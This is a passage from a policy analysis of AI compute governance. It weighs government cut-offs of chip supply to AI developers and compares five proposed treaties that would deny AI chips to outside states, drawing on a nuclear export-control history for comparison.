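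A cut-off could also punish a developer that has done nothing wrong. At $2.50 per chip per hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $6 million a day. But if the regulator had to hold a 60-day hearing first, the developer could finish half of a four-month training run before the decision. A short suspension followed by a prompt hearing would be a reasonable compromise, provided the developer could first save a copy of its model so that it lost time but not its work. The government could compensate the developer if the accusation proved false.

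The Washington judges accepted a hearing after the fact in the Anthropic case because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. But Anthropic argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

Political abuse is harder to guard against. A government could use its power to cut off dangerous developers against its critics, and the California judge's finding of retaliation makes that a realistic concern. Amodei would let the government block models only for specific risks and would add protections against political favouritism. The same limits could apply to a supply cut-off, but the Washington ruling shows how far a court may stretch a vague term. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that the government could now designate any contractor whose lawful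 restrictions it disliked. A law that punished a precise offence, such as training above a threshold without the required tests, would leave less room for such abuse.

Courts would also need to be able to suspend a wrongful order within days, because a developer that had lost its computing power could not serve its customers while it waited for a ruling. The California judgment came almost six months after the designation, and the Washington ruling came a month later.

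## Treaty proposals that deny chips to states outside

A developer that loses its suppliers in one country could move to another with looser rules. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls such a place a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. Several researchers have proposed treaties that would prevent this by denying chips to whole states that either haven't joined or don't supervise their AI developers.

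### Five designs

The strictest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto its technical body's decisions.

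Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would build on American-led export controls. An international agency would set safety standards for developing the most powerful models, and members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that met those standards. Belfield thinks the agreement needs only five active members: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. China would probably start outside the agreement, but could get chips by accepting verified safeguards.

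A third proposal, for an agreement among middle powers, assumes that neither superpower will cooperate at first. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars have not settled on what counts as a middle power.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify states, not companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also stop exporting specialised AI hardware to those states. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies regulate their own developers, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and use tools such as export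 controls to stop outsiders from undercutting them.

| Design | Members at the start | What outsiders lose | What members gain | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | United States, China and as many others as possible | AI chips, other advanced chips, chipmaking machines | Supervised use and production of AI chips | Sanctions, then sabotage or military action |
| Belfield | United States and allied chip suppliers | Large orders of the best AI chips | Access to those chips | No chips until the state complies |
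| Middle powers | States with 20% of world GDP and population | AI hardware and software, and the members' market for AI services | Shared protection against retaliation | Sanctions, then economic isolation and, in extreme cases, force |
| Trager and colleagues | States that meet the standards | Export markets, possibly AI hardware | Certification and open trade | Loss of certification |
| O'Keefe | United States and democratic allies | AI hardware | A share of the benefits of safe AI | Export controls |

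The MIRI and middle-powers agreements would stop superintelligence development, while the other three would let members keep building powerful models under supervision. A chip shortage would therefore interfere much more with the purpose of those three.

### MIRI's limits and its export articles

The MIRI agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of existing models, because many developers have released their models for anyone to download.

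Members would have 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running 8-bit operations at half their rated speed, they would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. An Nvidia B300 is rated at 3.4 times the speed of an H100, so an unmonitored cluster could contain only four B300s.

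Under Article VI, members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but would need the executive council's unanimous consent to sell one another chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build factories and then leave. Requests to sell either product to non-members would face a presumption of denial.

The article would also require authorisation to sell non-members any other chip made at 28 nanometres or better, or the machines that make such chips. This goes far beyond AI, because phones, laptops and cars use these chips. Non-members could still rent monitored AI chips in member states, unless members banned that too.

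If a member broke the rules, the council could impose extra monitoring, make it give up hardware or call for sanctions. Article XII would let members go further against any state that was developing superintelligence or about to start. As a last resort, they could sabotage its work, seize its chips or destroy them by military action, and other members would agree not to retaliate.

### How few chips a banned run needs

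1,000 H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit speed can perform 10^24 operations in about a month, so a state that wants to exceed MIRI's limit needs only 1,000 chips. In the shortfall formula, demand (D) is then 1,000, and the shortfall is zero for any state that can make or smuggle that many chips or already owns them. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, a figure Koopmanschap and Barten cite, so one in every 20,000 would be enough.

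Koopmanschap and Barten list three proposals with higher limits, one with a ban at 10^25 operations and two with bans at 10^27. A run of 10^27 operations would take a million H100s for a month, or about 81,000 for a year, and either cluster would be much harder to assemble from smuggled chips. But a higher limit would let members train far more powerful models, which the MIRI agreement is meant to prevent.

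Members would have to know where almost all of their own chips were to keep even 1,000 from an outsider. Belfield would start with a registry based on reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Scher and colleagues would track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation and require 14 days' notice before anyone moved one. Either system could reduce future diversion but would not recover chips already smuggled.

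Denying chips to an outsider has a better chance of limiting what it can do at large scale. The table gives estimates of how many H100-equivalents each possible dissenter owned at the end of 2025 and how many it could make without the other suppliers.

| State outside | Already owns | Could make alone in a year |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2.0–2.2 million | About 1.1 million in 2026, less without foreign memory |
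| Netherlands | Unknown, part of about 4 million | None |
| Taiwan | Unknown, part of about 4 million | Very few once its stock of memory ran out |
| United States | 14–16 million | No published estimate |

The 4 million is the combined stock of all countries other than the United States and China. Together, these other countries have about 18% of the world's AI computing power.

### China outside

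The estimate of 1.1 million for China assumes that Huawei makes 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and keeps its 80% share of Chinese output. Without stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, Huawei would make only around 580,000, assuming the type of memory doesn't affect its chips' speed.

Suppose Chinese companies would otherwise buy 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, a fifth of Nvidia's expected output, and smugglers bring in 330,000, the yearly average for 2024 and 2025. The shortfall is 4.6 − 1.1 − 0.33, or about 3.2 million. Chinese companies would struggle to serve as many customers as their American competitors, so the government might accept inspections in return for chips. Belfield's design depends on this incentive, which may be weaker than it looks, since Beijing has already turned away American chips that its companies needed.

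The same shortfall would not stop China from training a model with more than 10^24 operations, because it already owns about 2,000 times as many chips as it needs to do so in a month. Scher and colleagues therefore treat Chinese membership as essential. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, developers in another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

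China's membership would bring Huawei and SMIC under the treaty, and they are the only large source of AI chips outside the American-led supply chain. If the United States and China both joined, a country that stayed out would have almost nobody to buy from.

### The Netherlands or Taiwan outside

Members could easily deny new AI chips to the Netherlands, which has no factory for advanced processors. That would do little for the treaty, because the danger would come from the chipmaking machines ASML might sell to other outsiders. The damage from those sales would depend on who else was outside. If every country with advanced chip factories had joined, ASML would have hardly any outside customers able to use an EUV machine.

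If China were outside too, Dutch sales of EUV machines could undermine the whole restriction. SMIC would need fewer passes to print a layer and would lose fewer chips to errors. China's output of AI chips wouldn't rise at once, because memory is its scarcest input in 2026. But memory makers also use EUV machines, so that limit would probably ease as well. Members could try to withhold parts from ASML, whose optics come from Germany, but the German government has backed the Dutch against American pressure over the MATCH Act.

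If Taiwan refused to join, members would immediately lose TSMC's output, and with it most of their supply of advanced AI chips. Taiwan would run short too, because TSMC needs Dutch machines and American chip designs, and Taiwan has no large producer of high-bandwidth memory. If members withheld memory, Taiwan could finish very few AI chips after its stocks ran out, however many processors it made.

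This outcome would be acceptable under the MIRI agreement, which allows its council to limit chip production anyway. It would be disastrous for Belfield's and O'Keefe's designs, because members would have given up the freedom to regulate as they liked in return for chips that nobody could deliver.

Taiwan may also be unable to join, since China claims it and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under a three-way arrangement with Taiwan and the United States. But the comparison leaves out the veto that China would have, under the MIRI agreement, over the body that monitored TSMC's factories. That veto would give a government that claims Taiwan's territory a say over Taiwan's most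 valuable industry.

### The United States outside

A coalition of the other suppliers could cut the United States off from Taiwanese foundries, South Korean memory and Dutch chipmaking machines. The country would lose most of its supply of new AI chips, though some American production would continue because TSMC has a plant in Arizona, Intel owns EUV machines and Micron makes memory.

If the United States stayed outside the treaty, it would still have the chips it already owns. If American developers ran 15 million H100-equivalents at 40% of rated speed for a year, they could perform about 1.9 × 10^29 operations. Belfield gives almost the same number, 2 × 10^29, as a possible size for a single leading training run in 2030. A complete cut-off would therefore prevent American companies from expanding as planned, but for several years it would do little to stop them from training a dangerous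 model.

The United States could also retaliate within the chip industry, because its companies design nearly all the leading AI chips. Taiwanese and Korean factories that refused American orders would have few other AI chips to make, and developing competitive designs would take years. None of the five treaties offers a convincing way to stop the United States by withholding chips. The MIRI agreement avoids the problem by assuming that the United States leads the coalition.

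### Why a GDP threshold says little about leverage

The middle-powers agreement would start without either superpower, so it depends on what its members can withhold, which its entry conditions don't measure. The table compares two groups by approximate GDP and population in 2025.

| Possible members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Makers of EUV machines, leading AI processors or high-bandwidth memory |
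|---|---|---|---|
| India, Britain, France, Italy, Canada, Brazil, Spain, Mexico, Australia, Indonesia | About 22% | About 29% | None of the leading companies |
| Japan, South Korea, Netherlands, Taiwan | About 7% | Under 3% | ASML, TSMC, SK hynix, Samsung |

The ten countries in the first row could activate the agreement, yet a superpower could replace almost everything they withheld. The four in the second row could halt most of the world's production of AI chips but would fall far short of both entry conditions. A better condition would name the stages of production that members must control. For example, the export ban might start only after the countries hosting ASML and at least two of the three large memory makers had joined.

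GDP is more useful for judging an import ban, because sellers fear losing rich customers. Members with a fifth of the world economy could hurt American and Chinese AI companies by refusing to buy their services. The designers also expect membership to become more attractive as the coalition grows, until even a superpower would rather join than trade with a shrinking group of outsiders. That could happen over many years of ordinary trade, but it is less likely if a government thinks superintelligence is close and would give it a permanent advantage, because that government might accept very large economic losses for a short time. The designers acknowledge this and want the agreement in place early.

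Trager and colleagues also rely on import bans. A customs officer can identify a chip, but cannot tell by looking at a car or a medicine whether an uncertified AI system helped design it. The ban would be easier to enforce against AI services, because the customer usually knows which company runs the model.

### What shortens the time a treaty can hold

Belfield argues that outsiders cannot easily stockpile AI chips because each generation soon becomes outdated. This is true if members keep buying better chips, because an outsider's share of world computing capacity then shrinks quickly. Under the MIRI agreement, however, members could not develop faster chips, and the council could limit how many chips they made. An outsider's stockpile would then lose value only as the chips wore out, so stockpiling before the treaty starts would be more rewarding.

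Scher and colleagues considered having members destroy their chips and shut the factories. A country that later broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others plenty of time to intervene. They decided against this because they wanted to preserve ordinary AI services and think monitoring can work. Their choice leaves much less warning, since a state that leaves the treaty with its data centres intact could start a banned run the same day.

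A second problem is that training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The rate may have changed since then, and it varies with the task and the size of the model. The table shows how long an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would take to train a model as capable as one that needs 10^24 operations when the treaty starts. The last column assumes progress is twice as fast.

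| Years after the treaty starts | If the operations needed fall threefold a year | If they fall sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 81 days | 20 days |
| 3 | 27 days | 3 days |

Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

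As the number of chips needed for a given task falls, hidden sites also become harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use around 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. A program that searched satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. If requirements fall by two-thirds each year, work that takes 10,000 chips today will take 100 in 4.2 years.

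A developer could also spread one run over many small clusters. If 64 sites each had 16 H100s and slow connections halved their speed, together they would reach 10^24 operations in about 23 days. Under the MIRI agreement, chips networked to work together count as a single cluster, so this would be illegal in member states, but inspectors would first have to discover the connection. The method already works at a smaller scale. In 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-1 on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents, using roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, six times the level at which MIRI's inspectors would have to approve a run.

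To address these problems, MIRI proposes that treaty members ban research that makes general-purpose AI cheaper to train, helps developers train across scattered sites, or improves AI chips. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, and governments could interview them, monitor their employment and protect whistleblowers. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI, which would be hard to detect.

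A state outside the treaty can ignore a research ban, just as it can ignore the chip ban. If that state publishes a better method, developers everywhere can use it with the chips they already have. Belfield offers no comparable measure and assumes that progress will continue to depend on growing amounts of computing power. He says the case for his agreement would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training changed that.

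### The nuclear suppliers' record

Most of these designs borrow from nuclear controls. Belfield describes his agreement as an "NPT for AI", and O'Keefe's title refers to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also uses principles from the NPT. Under the NPT, members may supply nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only if inspectors can check how those states use it.

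In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published shared export rules in 1978. Pakistan was already getting around such rules. A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who had worked on uranium centrifuges for a Dutch contractor, returned home in 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan then bought components from companies in several European countries.

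Many of the sales were legal because the control lists mainly covered complete nuclear equipment and omitted general-purpose parts. The British branch of Emerson Electric, for example, sold Pakistan electrical inverters that could run centrifuges, and Britain restricted them only after some had been delivered. Governments kept adding parts to their lists, but Pakistan had learned to buy simpler components and finish them itself. China, which didn't join the suppliers' group until 2004, reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design and enriched uranium in the early 1980s. By the mid-1980s Pakistan could make enough enriched uranium for nuclear weapons, and it tested such weapons in 1998.

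Pakistan thus needed about ten years, a much longer delay than the Soviet Union faced with grain. It used parts just below the limit, middlemen and a large supplier outside the group, and these routes are also open to a state denied AI chips. Khan's network, which the suppliers had failed to stop, later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

India shows how an outsider can win an exemption. From 1992 the suppliers' group required buyers not recognised as nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections of all their nuclear sites, which India refused. India built reactors based on the Canadian design, but by the mid-2000s a uranium shortage forced it to run them well below capacity. The restrictions had made India's nuclear power more expensive but had not ended its weapons programme.

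In September 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group, then 45 countries, to exempt India. It wanted a closer partnership with India, partly as a counterweight to China. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that resisted. Any of them could have blocked the decision, but all eventually gave way. India opened its civilian sites to inspectors and repeated its promise not to test, but kept its weapons and kept its military sites closed. China went on to supply more reactors to Pakistan, arguing that an agreement made before it joined the group allowed this.

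A chip treaty could be vulnerable to the same kind of exemption if a leading member wanted an outsider as an ally. Under the MIRI agreement, China could veto an American request for an exemption and would be much harder to pressure than Ireland. The other designs, led by the United States and its friends, would have no member as strong as China to refuse such a request.

Chips are easier to restrict than nuclear goods in one respect, which is that fewer companies supply them. Belfield reports that each type of dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many stages of the AI chip supply chain have one to three companies. Pakistan could turn to another inverter maker, but only one company sells EUV machines, so a state it refuses cannot buy one elsewhere.

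Keeping outsiders below the amount of material they need is harder under a chip treaty than under a nuclear one. The IAEA has for decades used 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its benchmark for a possible bomb, whereas better engineering can cut the computing power needed for AI threefold every year. A chip treaty must also meet a higher standard. Scher and colleagues credit the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear states, but they note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired weapons. They would regard a single superintelligence built outside their agreement as comparable to a large nuclear war, so a treaty only as effective as the NPT would fail by that standard.

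### Pressure on members and unfairness to outsiders

A superpower outside the middle-powers agreement could undermine it by getting one member to leave. It could offer that member tariff relief or chips, or threaten to withdraw military protection. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan hold much of what such a coalition would need to withhold, and all three depend on the United States for their security. Each member would also know that the first to leave could probably get the best terms.

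The designers propose that all members respond together, so that no country faces retaliation alone. They also suggest heavy penalties for leaving, which could keep members in but would make cautious governments less willing to join. One of the designers accepts that the agreement would hold only if leaders were deeply convinced of the danger, including the danger that one superpower might dominate every other state. A government that joined mainly for trade benefits would leave when it received a better offer.

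Denying chips to outsiders also gives them a reason to make their own, as India did with reactors. Belfield replies that today's chip industry took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and that American export controls have already given China the same incentive. This is a fair answer for most countries, which could not afford to try. It is weaker for China, which is already expanding its memory chip production, and it would fail if the Netherlands supplied the chipmaking machines.

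The burden on poorer states is harder to justify. A country with no AI developer might lose access to chips because it lacked the regulators and inspectors needed for certification, even though it posed no danger. The MIRI agreement could also deny it the advanced chips used in phones and cars, while the two countries that created most of the risk sat on the council. Poorer states made a similar complaint about the NPT, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bans them for the rest.

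Belfield acknowledges the complaint and expects objections from large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. His agreement would do less harm to small buyers because it covers only large orders of the best AI chips, which he says make up less than 1% of advanced chips. His proposed agency would also promote access to AI, and members under O'Keefe's proposal would promise to share its benefits. Those promises would be more credible if the treaty guaranteed poorer members a set amount of supervised computing power and paid for the inspections they needed. This would take only a small share of suppliers' chips, since providing a thousand H100s for each of 100 countries would require 100,000, less than half a percent of Nvidia's expected output for 2026.
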